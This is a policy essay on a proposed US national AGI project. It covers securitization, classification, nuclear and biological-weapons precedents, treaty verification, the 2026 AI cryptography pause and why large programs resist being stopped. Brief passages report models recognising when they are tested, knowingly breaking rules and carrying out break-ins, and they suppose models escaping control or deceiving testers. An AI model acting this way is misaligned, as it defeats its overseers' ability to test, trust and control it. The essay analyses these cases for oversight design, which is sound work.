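The national and global appeals overlap more than Sears's account suggests. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) called the Commission's proposal a "suicide race" and a growing threat to US national security. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, but here he was speaking about the survival of the United States. He reached the opposite conclusion from the Commission because he saw AGI itself as the threat.

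### The audience for a different claim

Many Americans already fear AI itself. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data included in a comparison of surveys, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

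In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would turn this concern into law. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

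By the theory's test, Sanders has made a securitizing move with some moral support and no formal mandate, since the bill has not passed. The polls also do not show how much people would give up. Someone can worry about extinction and still oppose a ban, especially if China did not join it. Critics also have practical objections to the bill, such as Reason magazine's argument in November that it would criminalize AI systems that already exist. Still, a politician who warned about losing control would find some of the public already receptive.

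### When an emergency response is justified

Critics of a national project cannot simply object to emergency politics, because a ban or a pause would be an emergency measure too. Treating a problem as a security threat, known as securitization, can also be useful. Research on HIV/AIDS that Balzacq and colleagues discuss found that securitizing the disease raised awareness and brought in money, though it also risked giving soldiers priority for treatment and moving the response toward military and intelligence agencies. *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?* (Roe, 2012) disputes the idea that securitization always damages politics.

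A real threat may need a faster response than normal politics allows. If China were a few months from a system that could disarm the United States, a long public debate could be disastrous. The same would be true if an American company were about to lose control of its AI. Securitization theory mainly explains how people come to accept something as a threat, so it offers little help in telling a real threat from a false one. The imaginary missile gap of the late 1950s shows why people need separate evidence that a threat is real.

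The theory is also poor at prediction. According to Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, it describes a process without fully specifying what causes what. Nobody could have used it in November 2024 to calculate the chance that Congress would fund the Commission's project. Sears's account also has exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 while they were bitter rivals, although the treaty had no inspections and the Soviets secretly broke it.

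Floyd has proposed criteria for when securitization is morally right, which is a better approach than rejecting it altogether. For AGI, a reasonable standard would require public evidence that the threat is real, a measure likely to reduce it, and a date on which emergency powers expire unless Congress renews them. As worded, the Commission's recommendation meets none of these conditions. The proposed ban addresses loss of control more directly, but its supporters would still have to show that it could work while other countries continued to develop AI.

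## Secrecy, outside scrutiny and international agreements

The managers of a national project would classify much of what they learned, so the public would struggle to get evidence of danger. They would often have good reasons, since a rival could catch up by stealing the project's methods, and an enemy might learn from test results where the system was weak. But critics worry that the secrecy would also keep outside scientists, voters and foreign governments from checking whether the project was safe or what it was for.

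### What classification would take away

American officials can classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much they expect its release to damage national security. To see it, a person needs a security clearance and a "need to know," meaning a job that requires the information. People who leak it can go to prison. Officials also divide the most sensitive programs into compartments, so an engineer who trained a model might not be allowed to read another team's safety tests of it.

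The rules forbid officials from classifying something merely to hide a mistake. Outsiders struggle to enforce this because they have to challenge a decision about a document they have never seen.

AI companies keep many secrets too, but outsiders can still learn a good deal about their models:

| Current practice | What outsiders learn | What a secret project could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities, faults and tests | How the model behaved and what the developer checked | The same reports, for cleared readers |
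| Groups such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR test models | Whether the developer's account is right | Tests by cleared Americans and perhaps close allies |
| Other researchers repeat published work | Whether a result is real | A second team inside the project |
| Journalists report on accidents and rushed tests | What the developer would rather not publish | Official statements and illegal leaks |
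| Current and former staff speak publicly | What worries the people closest to the work | Complaints through official channels |

Critics of racing rely on these sources. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that models can often tell when someone is testing them. They cite a METR investigation and an incident report from the UK institute as evidence that models knowingly break rules. Advocates of a national project also benefit from openness. Aschenbrenner published his case for one after leaving OpenAI. If he had left a classified project instead, he would probably have needed the government's permission.

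Independent replication is easiest when researchers can share everything. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours. The AES result is harder to check because it only speeds up an attack. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the relevant theorem.

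### Three nuclear decisions

In the Franck Report of June 1945, seven Chicago scientists asked for a demonstration of the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. They also argued that other countries would soon have the bomb, so American safety would depend on an international agreement, and that few countries would trust a government that had used such a weapon without warning. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who may never have read it. A few days later four senior physicists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

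Leo Szilárd then collected 70 signatures for a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them. Secrecy rules required the petition to go through the Army. It reached Stimson's office on August 1, while Truman was still in Europe, and Truman apparently never saw it. After the war, the Army classified the petition, which prevented Szilárd from publishing it.

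The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from the public, nearly all of Congress and most of its own workers. This secrecy probably did not change the decision to bomb Hiroshima, because Truman's advisers had already considered demonstrating the bomb instead and feared that it might fail. But 70 scientists inside the project could not get a letter to the president, which is a bad precedent for an AGI project whose engineers might be the first to see a danger.

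President Truman heard objections to the hydrogen bomb before he approved work on it. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, eight scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission met in secret, and all opposed a crash program. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to seek a pledge from other countries not to build it first. The commissioners voted three to two against going ahead, but Truman overruled them in January 1950 after his advisers told him the Soviets could build one too.

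That debate excluded the public, most of Congress and every physicist without a clearance. A senator had let the secret slip on television in November, but the public could not read the scientists' report until the 1970s. In 1950 officials burned 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* because of technical details in an article by the physicist Hans Bethe. Still, a public debate so soon after the Soviet test might well have favored the bomb, so it is doubtful that openness would have changed the result.

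The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a better example for the critics. It created Restricted Data, a category that covers the design of atomic weapons and the production of their fuel. Such information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen, unless officials release it. The act also barred the United States from sharing this information with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project.

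Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to continue that cooperation after the war, but Congress wrote the act without knowing this. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the act, reportedly told Churchill later that it would not have passed in that form if he had known. Secrecy therefore probably changed this decision. Britain began its own bomb program in 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952, although some British ministers had wanted one anyway.

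A similar law for AGI could make a training method secret even if a graduate student had invented it at home. It would also be hard to enforce. In 1979 the government won a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

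### The cryptography pause

The government can make AI research secret without a national project. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration asked them to pause this work and that some officials feared China would steal it. The request stayed secret for months. All three companies paused, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News.

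On December 5 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. Anthropic had been much more open about its attacks in July, but those did not affect any system in use.

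There is a safety argument for this secrecy. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems to safer encryption in the first half of 2027, and many hospitals and small businesses will probably take longer. If the companies published a working attack now, criminals and spies could use it against systems that haven't switched yet.

Mathematical secrets can also last. IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, by 1974 and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until about 1990. AI could make such secrets much shorter-lived, and one person Reuters spoke to cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If Chinese researchers were looking for the same weaknesses, 90 days would not be enough time for most organizations to replace their encryption.

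Pausing the research is harder to justify than withholding an attack. The same source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, or about two-thirds of a 90-day lead. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the work, and that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that testing cryptography makes it stronger.

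The secrecy has already made it hard for outsiders to judge the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two government notices from December 2. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while in the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, but a bank's security staff cannot tell which of its systems are most exposed.

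The NSA is considering stricter rules, such as requiring security clearances for some cryptographers in the AI industry and letting the agency see significant findings first. Some foreign researchers could lose access to their own work, as they might under a law like the Atomic Energy Act. OpenAI's Sam Altman has defended the government's right to make such decisions, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue."

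VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime," though he thinks the government is acting sensibly. It may be, but outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they wanted its abilities for their own spies. Secret standards for approving models also have no natural end point, unlike secrecy about an attack, which can end once people have replaced the weak encryption.

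### Oversight from the inside

Defenders of a secret project can reply that people with security clearances would oversee it. Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies, congressional committees receive classified briefings, and cleared scientists can review the technical work. These overseers may learn far more about the project than outsiders learn about a private company.

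Suppose each outside researcher has a 1% chance of noticing a dangerous fault from published material. If 500 researchers look independently, at least one will almost certainly find it. Twenty cleared reviewers with the same information would have only an 18% chance. If full access raised each reviewer's chance to 10%, the panel's chance would rise to 88%. A small panel can therefore be effective if it actually has full access and its members do not all share the same blind spots.

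Scientists with security clearances have sometimes changed policy. In 1995 JASON, a group of academics who advise the government on secret matters, concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without very small test explosions. The study helped persuade President Clinton to support a complete test ban. At Los Alamos in 1950, cleared mathematicians working without help from the public found that the leading design for the hydrogen bomb would not work.

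Congressional committees have a weaker record. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew more than almost anyone outside the executive branch, but McMahon, its chairman in 1949, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. More recently, members of the intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Two senators among them hinted in 2011 that the public would be stunned, but secrecy rules kept them from explaining why. Congress ended the program in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed it.

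Inspectors general keep their jobs only as long as the president tolerates them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A president would be most likely to dismiss an AGI project's inspector when impatient for results, which is when the inspector would be most useful.

Staff could raise concerns through a dissent channel, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews technical objections, ideally with members from outside the objector's chain of command. But nobody has tested in court whether whistleblower law protects people who use such channels. Contractors are protected when they report "a substantial and specific danger," but an engineer might be unable to prove such a danger before an AI system had done harm. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make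 a catastrophe less likely.

Even good internal oversight might not earn public trust. Chessen and Martell point out that nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet people came to distrust it because they associated it with weapons and feared radiation. They expect a secret, military AGI project to raise similar suspicions. A foreign government would trust the project's internal reviewers even less than the American public would.

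### What foreign inspectors would need to see

If the United States and China agreed not to build superintelligence, each would want to check that the other was keeping its promise. To explain why such agreements are rare, Katzke and Futerman draw on the work of the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating but not so much that they learn how to defeat or copy what they inspect, and often no amount of access meets both conditions.

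Nuclear arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Inspectors of an AI project might similarly use a tamper-proof device that reported the size of a training run but not the method. Nobody has yet shown that such devices would withstand a determined government's attempts to defeat them.

A project with the level of security Aschenbrenner proposes would be especially hard to inspect. A Chinese inspector who could examine the computers closely enough to rule out cheating might also be able to steal the project's training methods.

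Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that the United States is keeping its promise. Inspectors with an 80% chance of catching any cheating, and no risk of false alarms, find nothing. The leaders' estimate should rise to about 83%. If secrecy rules kept the inspectors out of so many rooms that their chance of catching cheating fell to 20%, a clean report would raise the estimate to only about 56%. In one example from the RAND model, a country would hold back only if it was more than 80% confident that its rival would do the same, so the agreement would survive only with the more thorough inspection.

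Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They think states that understood the danger would have little reason to cheat, so inspections would mainly serve to establish trust at the start. They see a lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than technology. Their argument is weakest in assuming that both governments would value mutual restraint more than winning alone.

### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

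Katzke and Futerman think states could enforce a ban on building superintelligence, though they accept that states could not control AI in general, because military and civilian systems are nearly indistinguishable and both sectors use them widely. A superintelligence project would need the very largest data centers and specialized chips, which states could find using satellites and other intelligence. No economy would depend on superintelligence yet, so inspectors would not have to search every office and factory. States could protect military secrets by keeping the computers that train such systems away from those that run AI for the armed forces.

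Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology rather than a single wonder weapon. If they are right, superintelligence will develop out of products that companies already sell. The same data center can serve customers during the day and train a new model at night, so an inspector could count a million chips in a building without learning whether anyone there was trying to build superintelligence.

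Size is therefore easier to verify than purpose, and a treaty would have to limit the size of training runs. Such a limit would work for a while, but Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. If better methods each year halved the number of chips needed, a training run that takes a million chips today would take 125,000 in three years. The treaty's limit would have to fall as fast, and it would apply to more and more ordinary data centers. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough.

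Katzke and Futerman are right about detecting a huge training project in the next few years, but not about the whole path to superintelligence. A declared national project on its own guarded site would be easier to identify than similar work inside a company, but harder to inspect. A rival that could see the site but not enter it would have to guess how far the work had got.

### Bargaining from a monopoly

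The Baruch Plan of 1946 was the first attempt to control nuclear weapons through an international agency. An earlier American report had proposed that such an agency own the world's uranium mines and dangerous plants. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a national plant was peaceful, because any national plant would break the rules. Baruch added that no country could use its veto at the United Nations to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

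The Soviet Union instead wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any system of control. During the talks, the United States kept making bombs and tested two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan had no chance because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

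This does little to support Aschenbrenner's hope that a leader can win first and negotiate afterward. The United States had the only atomic bombs and still could not get its main rival to accept inspections. Its offer was also more generous than the one Aschenbrenner proposes, since it promised to give up its own weapons eventually. But Stalin had already started a crash program and was exceptionally hostile to foreign inspectors, so he might have refused any offer, including one from a country without a monopoly. China's leaders today trade with the United States on a vast scale and might be more flexible.

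Rendall and colleagues think modern proposals for an international AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles. They are more hopeful about sharing safety research. Their example is permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The locks came out of a secret weapons program, so classification does not rule out this kind of sharing.

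AI safety research may be harder to share with a rival than locks for nuclear weapons. A better lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Officials in a project meant to beat China would have to decide which discoveries were safe to share, and they would have good reason to be cautious. China might also suspect that an American safety tool had a back door.

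### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control."

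Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement released after the talks that included this commitment. By comparison, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its published summary of their meeting.

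The two governments have agreed to talk, but they have announced no inspections and no limits on computing power. The incident channel may be the most useful part of the arrangement if each side reports accidents quickly. Anthropic could tell METR and the public about its models' break-ins because the records were not classified. If a model from a secret American project broke into a Chinese network, American officials would first have to decide how much they could reveal, while Chinese officials tried to work out whether they were under attack.

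## Could a project be stopped once it had begun?

If inspectors or a project's own staff found a serious danger, somebody would still have to stop the work. NASA and the Soviet space program halted for many months after fatal accidents, but they always meant to resume. Ending a program for good is harder, because many people's money, jobs and reputations come to depend on it. Critics fear that an AGI project would continue after the reasons for starting it were gone, as the Manhattan Project continued after the threat of a German bomb had ended.

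### Why large programs keep going

Agencies defend their budgets. The economist William Niskanen, who had worked in the Pentagon, argued in 1971 that officials try to enlarge their budgets because pay, staff and reputation tend to grow with them. Legislators find this hard to resist because most of what they know about a program's costs and results comes from the agency that runs it.

Contractors and their workers also have far more at stake than individual taxpayers. A program that costs $20 billion a year costs the average American household about $150, and few people would write to Congress over that, but a town that gets 5,000 jobs from the program will fight to keep them. Economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains that small groups with a lot to lose organize more easily than large groups whose members each lose a little. Contractors can gain more support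 in Congress by spreading the work over many districts.

People also stick with their own bad decisions, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students who had chosen to invest in a failing division gave it more new money than students whose predecessor had made that choice.

Past spending can make it rational to finish a project that nobody should have started. Suppose a project will cost $100 billion and its result should be worth $120 billion. After spending $80 billion, the government learns that the result will be worth only $50 billion. Finishing costs $20 billion more, so it makes sense to continue. But if the finished system also had a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss of $50 billion would cancel out the benefit, and the government should stop. Much of an AGI project's danger would come near the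 end, when ordinary accounting most favors finishing.

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for what happens as engineers and managers build careers around a large system. Their skills are worth less elsewhere, so they have reason to keep it growing. They also understand the system best, so a president has to ask them whether to continue. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the adviser knows more than the person who must decide and wants something different. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in the technology industry's lobbying over China, because groups with inside information and an interest in competition have exaggerated foreign threats before.

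### Rendall's account of the bomb

Matthew Rendall, the first author of that paper, asks in a separate 2026 article how states come to adopt a technology that could destroy them, and why they then keep it. His main case is the atomic bomb. The article, *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, appeared in the European Journal of International Relations, and he summarizes it in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*.

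Part of his answer is timing. When the bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, or even a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, states had organized their defenses around nuclear weapons and would have found it difficult to give them up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people learn what harm a technology will do only after it has become hard to change.

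The other part concerns how nuclear weapons distribute risk. Many people believe they make major wars rarer, though any that occurred would be much worse. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, a president would face about a 4% chance of one during a four-year term, but the chance over a century would be about 63%. Each president can therefore reasonably hope to leave the problem to somebody else. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war could well kill them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems because it seemed distant and they felt powerless to prevent it.

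Future generations would bear most of the expected cost. In an earlier paper, *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, Rendall argued that this makes deterrence exploitative even if it works as its defenders say.

Rendall argues that leaders who understood the odds of nuclear war perfectly, but cared mostly about the next few years, would still keep the bomb, even without greedy contractors or stubborn officials. If he is right, reforming budgets and contracts would not be enough to make a dangerous program easy to end. His argument is less certain about the long-term odds, because nobody knows the yearly chance of nuclear war or whether it will stay the same.

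It is also unclear how well the argument fits superintelligence. Many people expect the danger to pass once engineers have made such a system safe, whereas the danger from nuclear weapons lasts as long as the weapons do. Rendall replies that making AI safe may be a long and messy process, and that success may not last. If a project trained a new model every six months, and each had a 2% chance of escaping control, the total risk over five years would be about 18%, but no single model would be an obvious place to stop.

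### The American nuclear complex after 1945

The United States had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons in 1960, about 60 times as many as in 1950, and the stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967. The bomb-making industry grew with the stockpile. In the early 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission began building uranium plants in Kentucky and Ohio, a plutonium parts factory in Colorado, and a reactor site in South Carolina that employed up to about 38,000 construction workers. In 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, which competed with Los Alamos to design new warheads.

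President Truman played down the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. According to The New York Review of Books, he announced it in January 1950 by saying that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission "to continue its work," then secretly ordered an all-out effort in March. The leader of an AGI project could similarly describe a dangerous new stage as a continuation of existing research.

The Soviet threat explains much of this growth, so the warhead figures alone do not show bureaucratic momentum. The period after the Soviet collapse is a better test. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and by September 2023 it had 3,748 warheads, 88% fewer than at the peak. But all three of its main weapons laboratories are still open, and Congress gave the weapons complex about $19 billion in 2024. Some of that money pays for safety and replacing old parts, but the government still found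 it much easier to cut warheads than to close the laboratories that designed them.

Walker (2020), in *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility*, notes that several states have abandoned nuclear weapons programs before completing them, but no fully fledged nuclear power has given up its weapons. South Africa dismantled seven warheads, but Walker does not count it because it had never built the weapons into its armed forces. He lists six changes that make a nuclear program nearly irreversible:

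1. The state builds factories, bases and command systems.
2. The armed forces write the weapons into their plans.
3. Rivals respond, which seems to confirm that the weapons are necessary.
4. The weapons become part of the national identity.
5. The government develops a public justification that officials cannot easily question.
6. Other powers accept the state's new status.

If AGI followed this pattern, the best time to stop a project would be before the military and other agencies came to rely on its systems. But the pattern may exist partly because states that finish a nuclear program wanted the bomb more from the beginning and would have kept their weapons even without these six changes.

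Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* offers a more hopeful view, that people abandon technologies that are no longer useful. This is little reassurance about AGI, which would probably be extremely useful until people lost control of it.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield that helped prompt China's 863 Program, shows how an organization can survive the failure of its original goal. The United States spent roughly $30 billion on the initiative in about ten years and never deployed the shield. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need a decade or more just to find out whether the proposed laser and particle-beam weapons could work.

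Some of the advice Reagan's officials received came from people with a stake in the program. Edward Teller, a founder of the Livermore laboratory, wrote to them praising the laboratory's X-ray laser, which would be powered by a nuclear explosion. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons work at Livermore, thought Teller's claims were badly exaggerated. Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985 after the laboratory's director refused to let him send a correction.

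President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal of the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1991 to stopping a small attack. The Clinton administration renamed the program's office in 1993 and concentrated on shorter-range missiles. The office's successor, the Missile Defense Agency, gets about $10 billion a year. In May 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a $175 billion plan that again includes interceptors in space. Inertia doesn't fully explain why the work continued, because North Korea's missiles gave later presidents a reason to pursue it. But an AGI project that failed to build AGI could similarly move on to cyber defense or military planning and survive until a president wanted to try again.

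### Programs that governments ended

Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak, and NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget in 1966. NASA still canceled the last three planned moon landings in 1970. Apollo had met its goal and the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the moon, so few politicians saw a reason to keep paying for it. NASA itself survived, and in 1972 Nixon directed it to build the space shuttle.

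Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in October 1993, after workers had dug 14 miles of tunnel and the government had spent about $2 billion. Its estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993. About half the states had bid to host the collider, but many of their legislators lost interest once Texas won. In June 1993 the House saved NASA's space station, which had contracts in far more states, by a single vote. The next day it voted 280 to 150 against the collider. The two votes illustrate Olson's theory well, although the collider also had fewer uses that a politician could explain to voters.

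The biological weapons program is the most encouraging case, because Nixon ended it while it was succeeding. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, he renounced the weapons in November 1969, just as 25 years of work had come to fruition. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years but continued its defensive research.

Outside scientists had helped build support for the decision. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), which celebrates the decision, recounts that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. He then advised his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Nixon also turned the program's main site, Fort Detrick, over to cancer research, so the decision did not simply eliminate a local employer.

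| Program | Main competitor | Military support | Why leaders could give it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | The Soviet Union, which had lost | Weak | It had met its goal |
| Super Collider | Europe, a friendly competitor | Weak | It was expensive and had no urgent use |
| Biological weapons | The Soviet Union, which kept its own program | Divided | Nuclear weapons already deterred attack |

Nixon's decision shows that a government can end a weapons program even when a hostile rival may continue its own. In all three cases, though, leaders could stop without believing they had put the country in danger. Supporters of a national AGI project think the country could lose its independence if it stopped. The project would also probably have strong military support, a capable rival and a product with many uses, which would make it much more like the nuclear weapons program than like any of the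 three in the table.

Apollo also had an unmistakable finish, which AGI lacks, so a project's managers could always say that the real goal was one model away.

### A state program or a private industry

AI companies have reasons to resist a halt. Their investors expect enormous returns, and their data centers generate a lot of local tax revenue, even though they employ few people once built. In August 2025, investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a political organization with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favor light regulation. Some company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, which suggests the industry is not united, but accepting a government order to stop would go much further than calling for a joint slowdown.

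Private companies and state programs tend to stop projects for different reasons. A company quickly drops a product that loses money, as R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) implies when it praises markets for showing which ideas work. It has much less reason to drop a profitable product that endangers everyone else. A government is slower to admit failure, but it can treat danger to the public as a reason to stop.

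A federal project would also be legally easier to stop than private development. Congress could refuse to fund it, and a president could order its engineers to stop training a model the same day. Stopping private development would require a law that covered every serious developer, and the government would have to defend that law in court and deal with companies that moved abroad. More than a billion people already use AI, so a broad law would also meet resistance from customers. However, a president who had promised to beat China would be less likely to want to stop a federal project.

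This comparison assumes that a project would replace the companies. Under the Commission's proposal, they would stay in business as contractors. Canceling the project would leave most of the engineers and data centers in private hands, and a government that wanted to stop AGI would face resistance from companies defending a federal contract as well as their investors' money.

Civilian and military programs can protect each other in less visible ways too. Cox et al. (2016) argue that Britain's wish to keep its nuclear submarine capabilities helps explain its commitment to civilian nuclear power, though the link never appears in energy policy documents. If the Pentagon relied on commercial data centers, it might oppose limits on them that had nothing to do with weapons.

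Federal ownership would give officials more say over AI companies, but also a financial reason not to stop them. The R Street Institute notes reports of preliminary talks in 2026 about the government taking stakes in AI companies or sharing their profits. Suppose the government owned 10% of companies together worth $2 trillion, and ordering a pause halved their value. Its stake would lose $100 billion.

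### Rules that could make stopping easier

Congress could set an expiry date, so that supporters would have to win a vote to keep the project going. This sometimes works. Congress let the independent counsel law lapse in 1999, after investigations had angered both parties. But the Defense Production Act, the source of the priority orders that the Commission wanted for AGI, also has expiry dates, and Congress has renewed it more than 50 times since 1950.

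Staged funding would release money for each phase only after the project passes a review. This limits how much money is at stake at each decision and gives outsiders regular chances to object. The Commission recommended multiyear contracts, which are nearly the opposite. They help companies plan but can make canceling early expensive. Even with staged funding, managers can promise a cheap first phase and then argue at every review that stopping would waste what the government has already spent.

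A third option is to decide in advance what would end the project. The United States has tried this with weapons costs since 1982, under the Nunn-McCurdy Act. A program is in "critical" breach if its cost rises 25% above its current baseline or 50% above its original one. The thresholds for a lower tier, a "significant" breach, are 15% and 30%, according to a Congressional Research Service brief. Since 2009, the legal presumption has been that a program in critical breach will end unless the secretary of defense certifies that it should continue.

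In practice, the secretary of defense usually lets a program continue after a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach. The Congressional Research Service counted 37 breaches between 2007 and 2015, 24 of them critical. Two papers from the watchdog group POGO differ on how many led to cancellations. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* reports that four of the 37 programs were canceled, while *How Congress Can Improve Oversight of Weapons Programs Acquisition* reports that only one of the 24 critical breaches led to a cancellation. On either count, about 90% or more survived.

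The Sentinel missile program recently survived a critical breach, which the Air Force reported in January 2024. Sentinel will replace the Minuteman III, which has more than 600 facilities in five states. That July, the Defense Department withdrew the program's development approval but decided to restructure and continue it, as Defense Daily's *DoD Review Of Sentinel Finds Further Cost Increases, Schedule Delays* reported. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) puts the cost at $141 billion or more and the delay to the first flight at about four years. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence*, the restructuring will be complete in 2026. The law did not stop the program, but the breach made officials reconsider the design and look for savings.

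An AGI project would need a stricter rule than the one for weapons. To certify a weapon, the secretary must find it essential to national security, which officials would say of any project meant to beat China. The power to waive a stopping condition should therefore belong to people outside the project and the department that runs it, such as the civilian board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design. Congress should also fix the conditions before the work starts. The Pentagon used to avoid cost breaches by resetting a program's baseline, until Congress added the original estimate as a second test. Managers under pressure could loosen safety conditions in a similar way, for example by deciding that a model which deceived its testers had only misunderstood them.

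Some conditions for ending the project could depend on China instead of the technology. The law could require an annual independent assessment of whether China was running a crash program, and end the American program if China was not. A similar rule about Germany would have been a useful check on the Manhattan Project. The assessment would work only if the assessors did not depend on the project for their budgets.

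Congress could also give people less reason to resist a halt. Contracts could keep paying laboratories at the same rate during a halt, as long as the laboratories used the time for safety research. Engineers would keep their jobs, as some did when Fort Detrick turned to cancer research, and a manager could report a dangerous result without putting the whole staff out of work.
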